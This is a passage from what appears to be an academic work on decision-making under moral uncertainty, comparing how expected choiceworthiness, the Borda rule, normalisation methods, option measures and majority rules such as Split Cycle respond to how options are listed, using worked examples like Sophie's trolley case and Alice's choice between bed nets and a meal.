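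Actualism seems to excuse people too easily, since it permits Priya to seal the records just because she is too lazy to remove the names. It also implies both that the professor ought to decline and that he ought to accept and write the review. Jackson and Pargetter answer, in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that he can still do everything he ought. If he accepted and wrote the review, he would no longer be obliged to decline, because it would be false that he wouldn't write it if he accepted. Gustafsson's answer in the walker's case works the same way.

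Gustafsson shows that, for a possibilist consequentialist, an act that is right on one list of options is right on every list that includes it. Splitting an act into more specific versions doesn't change whether it is right, because the act already has the value of its best version. This advantage of possibilism would matter a great deal here if it carried over to moral uncertainty.

That argument needs a single ranking of the versions. Suppose Priya now has equal credence in the two theories, both measure choiceworthiness in the same unit, and she maximises expected choiceworthiness. Publishing without names is worse than before on the benefit theory, perhaps because the incomplete data would mislead doctors.

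| Option | Privacy | Benefit | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish with names | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Publish without names | 4 | −6 | −1 |
| Seal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Publish the data", best version on each theory | 4 | 10 | 7 |

If she lists the versions separately, only sealing is permissible. If she merges them and scores publishing on each theory by the version that is best on that theory, publishing wins by 7 to 1, although neither way of publishing is permissible. That score combines the values 4 and 10, which no single version has together. She could instead score publishing by the version that is best overall, but she has to list the versions separately to find it.

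Portmore avoids the merged entry by asking what the professor can now control. If resolving now to write the review would make him write it, accepting and writing is an option, and he should take it. If no resolution would have any effect, accepting and writing isn't an option, and he should decline. In *What Are Our Options?*, Portmore counts only "scrupulously securable" acts as options, which are roughly the acts the agent would perform if she now responded to her reasons as she should.

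This approach works better for Priya than any of the three methods. If she can hand the file to a careful colleague today, publishing without names is one of her options, and under the original rankings she should choose it. If nothing she does now would get the names removed, she can only publish with names, so she should seal the records.

Priya may also be able to try to remove the names without being sure she will succeed. Portmore discusses a similar case, in which a golfer slices half his shots. He describes the golfer's option in terms of what the golfer controls, which is teeing off while trying not to slice. On this approach, Priya's option is to publish after trying to remove the names. Theories that only rank outcomes don't determine where that gamble ranks.

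### One choice or two

Bundling separate decisions into one raises the same question. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who can either kill one person or let two die, and can give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help local homeless people. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. The common-sense theory strongly favours letting two die and slightly favours helping the homeless.

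| Combination | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

Suppose that Jenny can choose lotteries and uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the theories' gains over a disagreement point. If she treats the choices separately, with the worst available value on each theory as the disagreement point, she should toss a fair coin for each choice. When there are only two options and the theories disagree, a lottery that follows one theory with probability *p* gives that theory a fraction *p* of its possible gain and the other theory 1 − *p* of its possible gain. At equal credence, the product is highest when *p* is one half, however much is at stake on each theory.

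If Jenny treats the two decisions as one choice among four combinations, the disagreement point is (−10, −10), the worst value on each theory among the undominated combinations. Letting two die and reducing extinction risk is a compromise that gains 19 on each theory, for a product of 361. The combination that is best on one theory gains 0 on the other, and the fourth combination has a product of 1. No lottery does better than the compromise, so she should choose it. If she instead takes her decisions one at a time, she tosses a coin for each, which makes all four combinations equally likely and is worth 0 on average on each theory. The compromise is 9 units better than this on both theories.

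Decision theorists call the narrower description of a choice a small world and the wider one a grand world. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that the grandest description is the most fundamental, but nobody can use it, and no smaller one is privileged. They conclude that a usable rule should give the same answer under many different small-world descriptions, a condition that Nash bargaining violates.

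Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem if the theories share a unit and the two issues are separable on each theory, so that the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its parts. Averaging by credence preserves these sums. Whichever charity gets the money, letting two die is 1 unit worse than killing one on total utilitarianism and 19 units better on the common-sense theory, so at equal credence it is 9 units better on average. Likewise, reducing extinction risk is 9 units better on average than helping the homeless. The best combination is therefore to let two die and give to reducing extinction risk, which are also the best options when each issue is considered separately. This would fail if, on one theory, someone who has killed owes her money to the victim's family, but then the issues really are connected, and Jenny ought to consider them together.

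Versions of expected choiceworthiness that normalise within each decision do have an analogue of the problem, although Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that expected choiceworthiness has no direct one. With two options, range and variance normalisation both make every disagreement between theories equally large, regardless of how much is at stake according to each theory. The table shows the verdicts if Jenny's credence in total utilitarianism is 0.55.

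| Rule | Two separate choices | One choice among four |
|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining | Kill one with probability 0.55, reduce extinction risk with probability 0.55 | Let two die, reduce extinction risk |
| Borda | Kill one, reduce extinction risk | Let two die, reduce extinction risk |
| Range or variance normalisation | Kill one, reduce extinction risk | Let two die, reduce extinction risk |
| Expected choiceworthiness, common unit | Let two die, reduce extinction risk | Let two die, reduce extinction risk |
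| My Favourite Theory | Kill one, reduce extinction risk | Kill one, reduce extinction risk |

Under the Borda rule and both kinds of normalisation, whether Jenny may kill someone depends on whether she decides about the money at the same time. My Favourite Theory gives the same answer either way, but only because it gives the common-sense theory no weight.

### Using a maximally specific list

If the list of options were maximally specific, Jenny would face a single choice, because she can add a donation to whatever she does about the killing. That choice would also cover everything else she can do. Possibilists typically go further and directly judge only whole courses of action that run until the last moment the agent can act.

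Nobody could write such a list. In *Option Ranges*, Chappell argues that an agent always has indefinitely many alternatives, so nobody can ever know that a given act was the best of them. Portmore accepts that the number may be infinite. If you will win a million dollars for thinking of any number above 10, then thinking of 11 is one maximal option, thinking of 12 is another, and so on without end, unless some numbers are too large for you to think of. He also imagines that God will give you as many days in heaven as the number you think of. If you can think of any number, there is always a better option, and Portmore concludes that none is permissible.

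My Favourite Theory, range normalisation and expected choiceworthiness with a common unit ignore exact duplicates, so an agent using one of them needs to list only one option for each kind of act that some theory distinguishes. An agent who misses a kind can still go wrong, as Priya would if she never thought of removing the names.

A more specific list of options makes things worse for the Borda rule, because it lists acts separately even when the differences between them are morally irrelevant on every theory. Suppose that Sophie has *a* ways of doing nothing, *b* ways of flicking the switch and *c* ways of pushing the man, and that every theory ranks the ways within each kind equally. Each way of doing nothing scores 20*b* + 20*c*, and each way of flicking scores 70*c* − 20*a*, so doing nothing wins whenever 2(*a* + *b*) is greater than 5*c*.

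If there is one way to do each act, 4 is less than 5, so she should flick the switch. But she could stand still, sit down, walk off or sing, all of which count as doing nothing, and there are probably far fewer ways to push a large man in front of a train. If there are four ways of doing nothing and one way of doing each of the other acts, 10 is greater than 5, so she should let five people die. If there are infinitely many ways, the Borda scores are undefined, and the rule gives no answer until someone decides what share of the list each kind of act should have.

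## Giving each option a size

An agent who must decide what share of the list each kind of act makes up can do so explicitly, by giving every option a size. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested this, and MacAskill adopted it in his thesis as his answer to Sophie's two-way switch. When someone splits an option, its versions divide its size between them, so listing "flick left" and "flick right" separately doesn't change the total.

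### How the repair works

A function that assigns sizes in this way is a measure. Area is a familiar example, since the area of a field is the sum of the areas of its plots. MacAskill and colleagues use a measure that gives all the options together a size of 1. An option's Borda score on a theory is the total size of the options the theory ranks below it, minus the total size of those ranked above it. The agent weights these scores by her credences, as before.

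Suppose each of Sophie's three options has size 1/3. Doing nothing ranks above options of total size 2/3 on the two Kantian theories and below options of total size 2/3 on utilitarianism, so with credences as percentages it scores 60 × 2/3 − 40 × 2/3 = 13⅓. The other scores are also a third of their unweighted values. If the switch moves both ways, each way of flicking it has size 1/6.

| Option | Score with one way to flick the switch | Score with two ways |
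|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 13⅓ | 13⅓ |
| Flick | 16⅔ | 16⅔ each |
| Push | −30 | −30 |

Options with a total size of 2/3 still rank below doing nothing on the Kantian theories, because 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3. The left and right versions are tied on every theory, so neither affects the other's score. They don't need equal sizes, since 1/12 and 1/4 would give the same table.

The repair also works for variance normalisation if the agent weights each option by its size when she calculates a theory's mean and variance. In the earlier example with options A to D, each option has size 1/4 and both theories have a variance of 54. If she splits D in two, each version has size 1/8. On T2, both versions are 12 units from the mean, so together they contribute 144 ÷ 8 + 144 ÷ 8 = 36 to the variance, which is what D contributed alone. A still wins if her credence in T1 is above 40%.

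Sizes also let the Borda rule handle infinite lists of options. If infinitely many options rank below a given one, counting them gives no finite score, but if their sizes are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, those sizes add up to 1/2.

Sizes also let variance normalisation handle some theories that have no best option. Total utilitarianism has no best possible world, since adding a happy person always improves a world. Andrew Sepielli objected that range normalisation therefore can't put such a theory on a scale when a list has no best or worst option. The variance can still be finite if the extreme options are small enough. Suppose an agent can create any number of happy people from one upwards, and a theory values creating *k* people at *k*. If the option of creating *k* people has size 1/2^*k*, the theory's mean and variance are both 2. If the sizes shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/*k*²,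 the mean is infinite and variance normalisation fails. So whether variance normalisation can put the theory on a scale depends on the sizes.

MacAskill adds that sizes make the Borda rule easier to use, because an agent can divide her options into a few groups and estimate the size of each group instead of counting the options.

Giving options sizes doesn't help every rule. My Favourite Option counts only first places, so sizes make no difference to it. MacAskill and colleagues also can't see how a measure would stop My Favourite Theory from depending on how finely the agent divides theories, so they think their objection to that rule stands.

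### The size of the push

MacAskill and colleagues note that splitting an option would still leave the scores unchanged if Sophie's three options had unequal sizes. That is correct, but the verdict does depend on the sizes, as the following calculation, which is not in their book, shows.

Let doing nothing, flicking the switch and pushing the man have sizes *a*, *b* and *c*, which add up to 1. An option's score is the sum of its margins against the others, each multiplied by the other option's size. Doing nothing beats both alternatives by 20, and flicking beats pushing by 70.

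- Doing nothing scores 20*b* + 20*c*.
- Flicking the switch scores 70*c* − 20*a*.
- Pushing the man scores −20*a* − 70*b*.

Flicking the switch wins if 70*c* − 20*a* > 20*b* + 20*c*, which simplifies to 50*c* > 20(*a* + *b*). Since *a* + *b* = 1 − *c*, this holds when *c* is greater than 2/7, or about 28.6%.

So the choice between doing nothing and flicking the switch depends only on the size of pushing the man, an option that can't win whatever the sizes are. Flicking's one advantage is its large margin over pushing, and the size of pushing determines how much that margin counts.

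With equal sizes, the push has 1/3, just above the threshold, whereas the unweighted four-entry list in effect gave it 1/4, which is below. Using a measure prevents a new description from moving the push across the threshold, but someone still has to decide which side the push belongs on.

Some verdicts don't depend on the options' sizes. Julia's retrial beats conviction by 30 and acquittal by 38, while acquittal beats only conviction, also by 30, so the retrial has the highest score whatever the sizes.

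Even when versions of an option share a size, adding one can change the choice if theories rank the versions differently. In an earlier example, adding a version of the nets with a delivery charge made Alice buy the ordinary nets instead of the meal. Suppose the meal has size 1/2 and each version of the nets has 1/4. The meal beats both versions by 20, so it scores 10. The ordinary nets lose to the meal by 20 and beat the version with the charge by 100, so they score −20 × 1/2 + 100 × 1/4 = 15 and still win. They win whenever the version with the charge, which nobody would choose, has more than a fifth of the total size.

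Variance normalisation can be even more sensitive to the size of a bad option. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) describes ten options, only two of which are reasonable on either of two theories.

| Option | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| O1 | 100 | 95 |
| O2 | 95 | 100 |
| O3 to O9 | 0 | 0 |
| O10 | −10,000 | 0 |

The theories are mirror images apart from O10. If the agent has equal credence in them, variance normalisation requires O2, because T1 gives O10 a very low value, which increases T1's variance and so reduces its influence. With ten equal sizes, variance normalisation requires O1 only if the credence in T1 is above 98.7%. Without O10, the threshold would be 50%. If O10 has a size of only one ten-thousandth and the other options are equal in size, the threshold is still about 72.7%. An agent would need to know the size of a terrible option very precisely to tell which of two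 good ones to choose.

### Candidate measures

In MacAskill's thesis, an option is a proposition that the agent can make true, understood as a set of possible worlds. Its size should represent how much of the space of possibilities it covers. "Tim picks up a cup" covers more than "Tim picks up a whisky-filled cup at 2am on 25 December 2013". If there are infinitely many worlds, counting them won't capture this difference, so MacAskill needs a measure. He mentions four candidates but doesn't choose between them, because he thinks a convincing argument for one would take volumes.

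Volume in phase space is the most physical of these measures. Each point in phase space specifies the location and velocity of every particle, and an option's size is the volume of the region in which the agent takes it. Physicists have a good reason to use this measure, since the volume stays constant as an isolated system evolves, but that has no obvious bearing on what Sophie should do. There are presumably far more arrangements in which she leaves both the switch and the man alone than arrangements in which she pushes him. The push would then fall well below 2/7, so she should let five people die.

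Description length gives more weight to simpler worlds, where a world's complexity is the length of its shortest description in a fixed language. Usually, each additional binary digit halves the weight. Suppose for simplicity that each of Sophie's options corresponds to one world. If the three descriptions are equally long, each option has size 1/3 and she should flick the switch. But a change of language could easily make the description of the push one digit longer than the other two. The push would then have size 1/5 and the other options 2/5 each, and she should do nothing.

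The principle of maximum entropy selects the most even distribution that is compatible with the constraints the agent accepts. If she accepts none, every option on the list gets the same size, which is a third if there are three options and a quarter if there are four. The sizes therefore depend on how the options are listed, which is the effect MacAskill introduced the measure to remove.

The remaining candidate is the agent's prior probability, which is how likely she would consider each set of worlds if she had no evidence. Two agents with the same options, theories and credences could then get different verdicts because one of them started out thinking that people rarely push each other in front of trains.

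MacAskill would rather rely on our intuitive grasp of an option's size than on any of these accounts, and he thinks this is enough for practical purposes. Intuition is reliable when one option is a way of doing another. In Tim's example, picking up a whisky-filled cup at a particular time is one way of picking up a cup, so it can't be the larger of the two. But the options on a list exclude one another, so none of them is a way of doing another. Sophie can't tell by intuition whether pushing a man takes up 25% or 33% of what she could do.

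### Dividing the possibilities

Probability theory has a similar problem. Under the principle of indifference, we assign equal probabilities to possibilities if we have no reason to think one more likely than another. Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres. The probability that the next cube has an edge shorter than 1 centimetre is 1/2 if we treat all edge lengths as equally likely, 1/4 if we treat all face areas (up to 4 square centimetres) as equally likely, and 1/8 if we treat all volumes (up to 8 cubic centimetres) as equally likely. Philosophers call such cases Bertrand-style paradoxes, after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand.

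Sophie can divide her options evenly in several ways too. She might give each option an equal share, or first divide the possibilities by whether she intervenes or by whether she touches the man.

| How Sophie divides the space | Do nothing | Flick | Push | Scores for doing nothing and flicking | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal shares | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 13⅓ and 16⅔ | Flick |
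| Half for not intervening, half for intervening | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 10 and 7½ | Do nothing |
| Half for touching the man, half for not touching him | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 15 and 30 | Flick |

Both of the uneven divisions start from a distinction that some moral theories take seriously, and nothing in the idea of size favours either.

Tarsney applies the comparison to the idea of "equal say" that motivates variance normalisation. He thinks both principles are less appealing because there are many ways to treat theories equally, just as there are many ways to treat possibilities equally. In *Impartial Ordinalism*, Nehring (2023) raises a parallel problem for the Borda rule. He compares the rule's equal steps between ranks with equal probabilities assigned out of ignorance, and suggests that ignorance rules out expected-value reasoning in both cases.

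Tarsney also objects to using a measure in the Borda rule, because he doubts that any natural measure can avoid making the verdict implausibly sensitive to irrelevant empirical facts about the agent's situation. Suppose, for example, that Jason measures each option by the number of ways he could carry it out. Applicants B and C could start on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, but A, the single mother, could start only on Monday. Hiring A then has size 1/7, and hiring B and hiring C each have size 3/7. B scores about 2.9, A scores 0 and C scores about −2.9, so Jason should hire B. If A could also start on any of the three days, Jason should hire C, even though A isn't hired in either case and none of his moral views attaches any importance to the starting day.

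To avoid this, an agent could ignore differences that don't matter on any of her theories. She would group the options that all her theories rank equally and give each group the same size. The two ways of flicking the switch would then have a combined size of 1/3, and the three starting days wouldn't affect the sizes. But suppose Sophie has a credence of one in a thousand in a theory that ranks flicking the switch left above flicking it right. This tiny change in her credences gives her four groups instead of three, which reduces the size of the push from 1/3 to 1/4. Doing nothing now scores about 15 and flicking the switch about 12.5, so she should let five people die.

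### Weighting options by how often they come first

Nehring derives the weights from the rankings. In his "Pluri-Borda" rule, an option's weight is the proportion of voters who rank it first. His 2023 talk lists moral uncertainty as a possible application, with theories in place of voters and credences in place of vote counts.

In Sophie's case, doing nothing comes first on both Kantian theories and has weight 0.6. Flicking the switch comes first on utilitarianism and has weight 0.4. Pushing the man never comes first, so it has weight 0. Doing nothing scores 20 × 0.4 = 8, flicking scores −20 × 0.6 = −12, and pushing scores −40. If the switch can be flicked left or right, those two options tie for first on utilitarianism and can have weight 0.2 each. The scores stay the same, and Sophie should do nothing in both versions.

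The push has no weight because it is Pareto-dominated. Flicking the switch is better than the push according to utilitarianism and sophisticated Kantianism, and equally good according to simple Kantianism. With three equal sizes, flicking the switch wins only because it beats an option that Sophie has no reason to consider, much as the migraine proposal decided which application Abdullah should fund. If she excludes the push, doing nothing wins by 60 to 40, whatever sizes the two remaining options have. The reversal is still bizarre, as MacAskill and colleagues say, but it is far from clear that flicking the switch was the right verdict to preserve.

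Nehring gives the scores an intuitive interpretation, in which two theories are drawn at random with chances equal to their credences. An option's score is the chance that the first theory ranks it above the second theory's top option, plus half the chance that it is the second theory's top option. Doing nothing scores 0.54 and flicking the switch scores 0.44.

He also proves that only this weighting meets two conditions. The first is that dominated options get no weight. The second is that when two distributions of votes are blended, their weights blend in the same proportions. If all the voters have the same ranking, every option except their favourite is dominated, so the favourite gets all the weight. Any other distribution is a blend of unanimous ones, so the second condition determines its weights.

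The rule also gives no weight to the nets that carry a delivery charge, because they are dominated. Alice should therefore buy the meal, which scores 8 against −12 for the ordinary nets. In Nehring's more extreme example, an agent is 99% confident in a theory that ranks *a* just above *b*, and has 1% credence in a theory that ranks *b* first and *a* last. If 100 further options rank below *b* on both theories and above *a* only on the unlikely one, the unweighted Borda rule selects *b*. Under Nehring's rule, the extra options have no weight and *a* wins. A measure would also prevent the reversal, provided the 100 options together take up no more than 98% of the space.

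But the rule has its own problems with near-duplicates. Suppose Alice can again buy nets from a local factory or an importer, and has the following credences.

| Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 51% | Meal, factory nets, imported nets |
| 24% | Factory nets, imported nets, meal |
| 25% | Imported nets, factory nets, meal |

The meal beats each kind of nets by 2, and the factory nets beat the imported ones by 50. With weights of 0.51, 0.24 and 0.25, the meal scores about 1.0, the factory nets 11.5 and the imported nets −13.0. Under this rule, Alice should buy the factory nets, although she is 51% confident that the meal is better. If the importer closes, she should buy the meal. The two kinds of nets are clones in Tideman's sense, and removing one changes whether the meal wins, so the rule violates clone independence. Nehring's weighting guarantees clone independence only for clones that tie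 with each other.

Under this rule, an option can also become impermissible because a theory ranks it higher than before. If the theory with 25% credence comes to rank the factory nets above the imported ones, the imported nets no longer come first on any theory and have no weight. The meal then scores about 1.0 and the factory nets −1.0, so the factory nets become impermissible.

Nehring defends both results. Imported nets are a relevant comparison as long as some voters rank them first, and the factory nets do much better against them than the meal does. When nobody ranks them first, that comparison should lose its influence. He thinks the intuition that improvement can't hurt an option assumes nothing else changes, but here the weights change too. This reasonably explains how the rule works, but Alice would still have to explain why she stopped buying the factory nets when their standing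 improved. Nehring doesn't claim that his weighting is ideal.

### Available options or all possible options

A measure assigns sizes to options, but the agent still has to decide whether to measure only the available options, as narrow versions of a rule do, or all conceivable ones, as broad versions do. MacAskill and colleagues lean towards narrow versions because they are easier to use and offer a better solution to a problem they call infectious incomparability. Some theories hold that certain options can't be compared, and even a small credence in such a theory threatens to make options incomparable overall.

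Sepielli's objections to range normalisation apply to narrow rules in general. One is that such rules can't account for a decision having higher stakes for some theories than for others. MacAskill and colleagues reply, as they do to the objection about inconsistent values, that the normalised numbers are only a device for reaching a decision.

That reply deals with comparisons between theories, but stakes also vary within a single theory. In Jenny's case, total utilitarianism ranks killing one person 1 unit above letting two die, and reducing extinction risk 19 units above helping the homeless. This ratio doesn't depend on any comparison with common-sense morality, but a narrow rule discards it by scaling both gaps to the same size. Gustafsson argues that the Borda rule and variance normalisation can each prescribe a series of choices that has lower expected moral value, according to every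 theory, than the opposite choices.

MacAskill and Ord have also argued for broad normalisation. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, they and Cotton-Barratt prove that every narrow method of the kind they study can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate decisions. They regard this as a reason to reject narrow methods, though not necessarily a decisive one. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online post about joint work with the same three philosophers, reports that no way of normalising theories can respect their unanimous verdicts, avoid letting one theory dictate and also be independent of irrelevant alternatives. Replacing variance with another statistic therefore won't remove the problem.

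Their broad method gives every theory the same expected variance across all the sets of options that the agent might face, weighting each set by her prior probability of facing it. It uses sets instead of one list of all conceivable options because a theory's verdict on an option may depend on what else is available. The weighting requires another measure, over decisions instead of options.

Jenny's case shows how much that measure matters. Suppose she can face only two kinds of decision, one about killing and one about donating, and has credence 0.3 in total utilitarianism and 0.7 in the common-sense theory. With two options, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap between them, so a gap of 1 gives 0.25 and a gap of 19 gives 90.25.

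| Prior probability that a decision is about killing | Expected variance, total utilitarianism | Expected variance, common-sense theory | Where Jenny should donate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.25 | 9.25 | Reducing extinction risk |
| 1% | 89.35 | 1.15 | Helping the homeless |

If decisions about killing are rare enough, the common-sense theory's small preference for helping the homeless makes up a large part of that theory's expected variance and gains influence. Jenny's choice between two charities therefore depends on how likely it was, before she had any evidence, that she would have to decide whether to kill someone.

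A broad Borda rule has a similar problem. Suppose an agent has 99% credence in a theory that ranks *a* above *b* and 1% credence in a theory that ranks *b* above *a*. If the options between them make up 0.1% of all conceivable options on the likelier theory and 50% on the other, then under the rule she should choose *b*, because 1 × 50 is greater than 99 × 0.1. Even if *a* and *b* are her only options, the verdict depends on the sizes of acts that nobody can perform.

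Tarsney considers scopes between the two extremes, such as all the decisions one agent faces in her lifetime, or all the decisions actual agents face. He suspects that the best methods will use an intermediate scope, though he would rather compare theories by their content wherever possible. With a lifetime scope, Jenny would not have to assign sizes to impossible acts, but her donation today would depend on decisions she won't face for years. She would also have to count the decisions in her lifetime, and the total depends on whether she treats the killing and the donation as one choice or two.

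## Rules that ignore duplicates and what they cost

An agent who doesn't want to assign sizes to options can choose a rule that never counts them. Listing an act twice then makes no difference. Several rules come close to this, but each has a drawback.

### A fixed common scale

Expected choiceworthiness ignores duplicates if the theories share a unit that doesn't depend on the option list. An option's total then depends only on its value on each theory and the agent's credences. In the opening example, Up and Down keep their scores if the agent adds ten copies of Up, or an option worth −1,000 on both theories. Adding an option can change the scores of the others only if one of the theories itself makes their value depend on what else is available, as in Horton's verdict on saving one child.

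For this to work, MacAskill and colleagues say, each theory must fix how large the gaps between its options are relative to one another. One way to find these sizes is to look at the theory's verdicts on gambles. Suppose a form of utilitarianism counts saving one person for certain as exactly as good as a 50% chance of saving two. Then it treats the step from saving nobody to saving one person as being as large as the step from one to two. The method fails for theories whose verdicts on gambles break the axioms of expected utility theory, and theories that stay close to common sense may well do so. Kant, for example, holds that murder is worse than lying, and lying worse than failing to help someone in need. According to MacAskill and colleagues, there need not be any gamble between murder and failing to help that is exactly as bad as lying, in which case lying has no definite place on a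 scale between them.

The units must also match across theories, and for many pairs of theories nothing seems to settle the exchange rate.

An agent who does have a common unit faces another problem, which Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call fanaticism. Their example is a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. If the agent gives this theory a credence of one in a thousand, a drive that kills a hundred insects counts as a tenth of a human killing, so she should almost never drive. Range and variance normalisation prevent this by shrinking such a theory's numbers to fit the list of options, which also makes these methods depend on that list.

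### Approval voting

Approval voting needs much less information from the theories. For each option, the agent adds up her credence in the theories that permit it, and the options with the highest total are permissible.

Tarsney argues that every moral theory supplies at least this much information, because a theory that never marked any option as eligible for choice couldn't guide action. The hardest case is scalar utilitarianism, which ranks acts as better or worse but has no notion of obligation. Tarsney replies that a fully informed agent who accepted the theory and didn't choose the best act would be making a clear rational mistake, so the theory in effect singles out the best act.

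If each theory permits only its favourite, approval voting is the same as My Favourite Option, which Newberry and Ord describe as approval voting without strategic votes or deals. Alice's problem with the two suppliers then returns, and the meal wins. She avoids this if, on enough of her theories, the choice of supplier is too trivial for either one to be wrong. If theories with a combined credence of more than 0.09 prefer the importer but also permit the factory, the factory nets' score rises from 0.31 to more than 0.40 and they beat the meal.

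The drawback of these rules is that the result depends on how many options each theory permits. When Julia's three theories permit only their first choices, conviction wins with 35%. When they also permit their second choices, the retrial wins with 100%, while acquittal gets 65% and conviction 35%. Theories that permit more options can also make the rules permit an option that nobody has a reason to take. If the theories that favour nets also permit buying them with a delivery charge, buying them with and without the charge both get 0.60, so Alice is permitted to pay the charge for nothing.

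The lines must also stay fixed when the list changes. Suppose Abdullah's theories permit every application that is at least as good as the average of those submitted. Without the migraine proposal, both theories permit disease eradication and only one permits cash transfers, so he should fund disease eradication. Adding the proposal, which all-species utilitarianism values at −50, lowers that theory's average from 15 to −1.25. The theory then permits cash transfers too, so they tie with disease eradication.

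### Majorities

Majority rules compare options two at a time. One option beats another if the agent is more confident that it is better than that it is worse. An option that beats all the others is a Condorcet winner. MacAskill and colleagues say that voting systems that elect a Condorcet winner whenever there is one are the "gold standard" in voting theory.

Doing nothing is the Condorcet winner on Sophie's list because it beats every other option by 60 to 40, however many ways there are to flick the switch. Copies of an option add contests with the same result, and a majority rule doesn't add the results up. Sophie therefore gets the same answer on every list, but that answer is to let five people die. This consistency won't satisfy anyone who thinks she should obviously flick the switch.

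MacAskill and colleagues use a tennis tournament to compare the Borda rule with majority rules. Player A beats everyone, but always in a final-set tiebreak. Player B loses to A by two points and beats everyone else in straight sets. A majority rule gives the title to A and the Borda rule gives it to B, and they don't think either answer is obviously right.

Majority rules also ignore how much is at stake. If any theory has credence above one half, its favourite option beats all the others, so these rules agree with My Favourite Theory, including in Jenny's case. With equal credence in two theories, two options tie whenever the theories rank them in opposite orders. The migraine proposal that is worth 10.01 to humans and −50 to all species then ties with every other application, so a majority rule permits it.

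### Resolving the cycles

When majorities go in a circle, as Jason's do, there is no Condorcet winner, so a majority rule needs another way to choose. The Simpson–Kramer method picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest, which in Jason's case is C.

This method ignores exact duplicates but not near-duplicates. Suppose Alice can buy nets from a factory, an importer or a co-operative.

| Credence | Ranking |
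|---|---|
| 18% | Factory, importer, co-operative, meal |
| 18% | Importer, co-operative, factory, meal |
| 18% | Co-operative, factory, importer, meal |
| 46% | Meal, then the three suppliers level |

With one supplier, the nets beat the meal by 54 to 46. With three, each supplier's nets still beat the meal by 8 points, but they also lose to another supplier's nets by 18 points (36 to 18). The meal's worst defeat, 8 points, is now the smallest, so the method permits only the meal, although it loses to every other option.

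Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, propose a rule that avoids this. The agent marks the win or wins with the smallest margin in each cycle of majorities, and discards the marked wins once she has gone through every cycle. The remaining wins count as defeats, and the undefeated options are permissible. At least one option is always undefeated. In Alice's case, the three wins among the suppliers form a cycle with equal margins, so she discards them all. The suppliers' wins over the meal aren't in any cycle, so the meal is defeated and she may buy nets from anyone. In Jason's case, the agent would discard B's 20-point win over C, which leaves C undefeated.

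Holliday and Pacuit prove that Split Cycle satisfies clone independence, but they think that condition is too weak. Their example is a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, which used the alternative vote, one of the few clone-independent rules.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 37 | Republican, Democrat, Progressive |
| 29 | Democrat, Progressive, Republican |
| 34 | Progressive, Democrat, Republican |

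The Democrat beats each rival head to head, and would win if the Republican stayed out. With all three running, the Democrat has the fewest first places and is eliminated first, and the Progressive wins. The Republican changes the result without winning, even though it isn't a clone of either rival. Holliday and Pacuit therefore require that an option that would win without a newcomer, and that beats the newcomer, should still win when the newcomer joins. Split Cycle meets this condition. In Jason's case, it allows A's arrival to stop B from getting the job, because A beats B. This fits MacAskill's defence of such changes, in which A's claim against B weakens B's claim against C.

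The McKelvey uncovered set is a more cautious majority rule. Duggan (2011), in *Uncovered Sets*, gives the exact definition. One option covers another if

- it beats the other option,
- everything that beats it also beats the other option, and
- everything that beats or ties with it also beats or ties with the other option.

The permissible options are those that nothing covers. Gillies's version drops the last clause and Bordes's drops the second, but all versions give the same result when no two options tie. Exact duplicates always tie, so the choice of version can matter when there are duplicates. McKelvey's version ignores exact duplicates and satisfies clone independence. Holliday and Pacuit note that Fishburn's version can violate clone independence when there are ties.

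The uncovered set depends on the direction of each majority but not its size, so Tarsney's complaint that Borda scores contain invented information does not apply to it. It also gives the agent less guidance. It permits only doing nothing in Sophie's case, but it permits choosing any of the three applicants in Jason's.

Under both rules, adding a dominated option can make another option permissible but never makes one impermissible. The following rankings show this for Split Cycle.

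| Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30% | X, Y, W, Z |
| 20% | Y, W, Z, X |
| 20% | W, Y, Z, X |
| 30% | W, Z, X, Y |

Every theory ranks W above Z. Without Z, W beats X, X beats Y, and W ties with Y, so only W is permissible. Adding Z creates a cycle, because Z beats X by 40 and loses to Y by 40. The agent discards the smallest win in the cycle, X's 20-point win over Y, and Y becomes permissible. Adding a dominated option can also enlarge the uncovered set. If three equally likely theories rank five options V W Z X Y, X Y V W Z and W Y Z X V, adding Z, which W dominates, makes Y permissible. The agent could remove dominated options first, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest, but this fix is as fragile here as it was for Abdullah. The Simpson–Kramer method doesn't need it, because no option loses to an added dominated option by more than it already loses to the option that dominates it.

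### When a theory gains credence

MacAskill and colleagues reject majority rules because these rules can violate a condition they propose, called Updating Consistency. Suppose a theory and the rule both rank one option above another. If the agent raises her credence in that theory and lowers her credence in the others proportionally, the rule should still rank that option higher.

In the test case, a military commander must take aid through enemy territory. She can (A) bomb a hospital as a distraction, which kills 10 civilians but lets all 200 soldiers on the two sides survive; (B) bomb an ammunition factory, which kills 10 engineers and leaves 90 soldiers alive on each side; (C) go in moderately armed, which leaves 75 alive on each side; or (D) go in heavily armed, which leaves 95 of her soldiers alive and none of the enemy's.

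| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| T1: minimise deaths | 5/16 | A, B, C, D |
| T2: the same, but enemy soldiers don't count | 3/16 | D, A, B, C |
| T3: like T2, but killing as a means is mildly worse | 3/16 | D, A, C, B |
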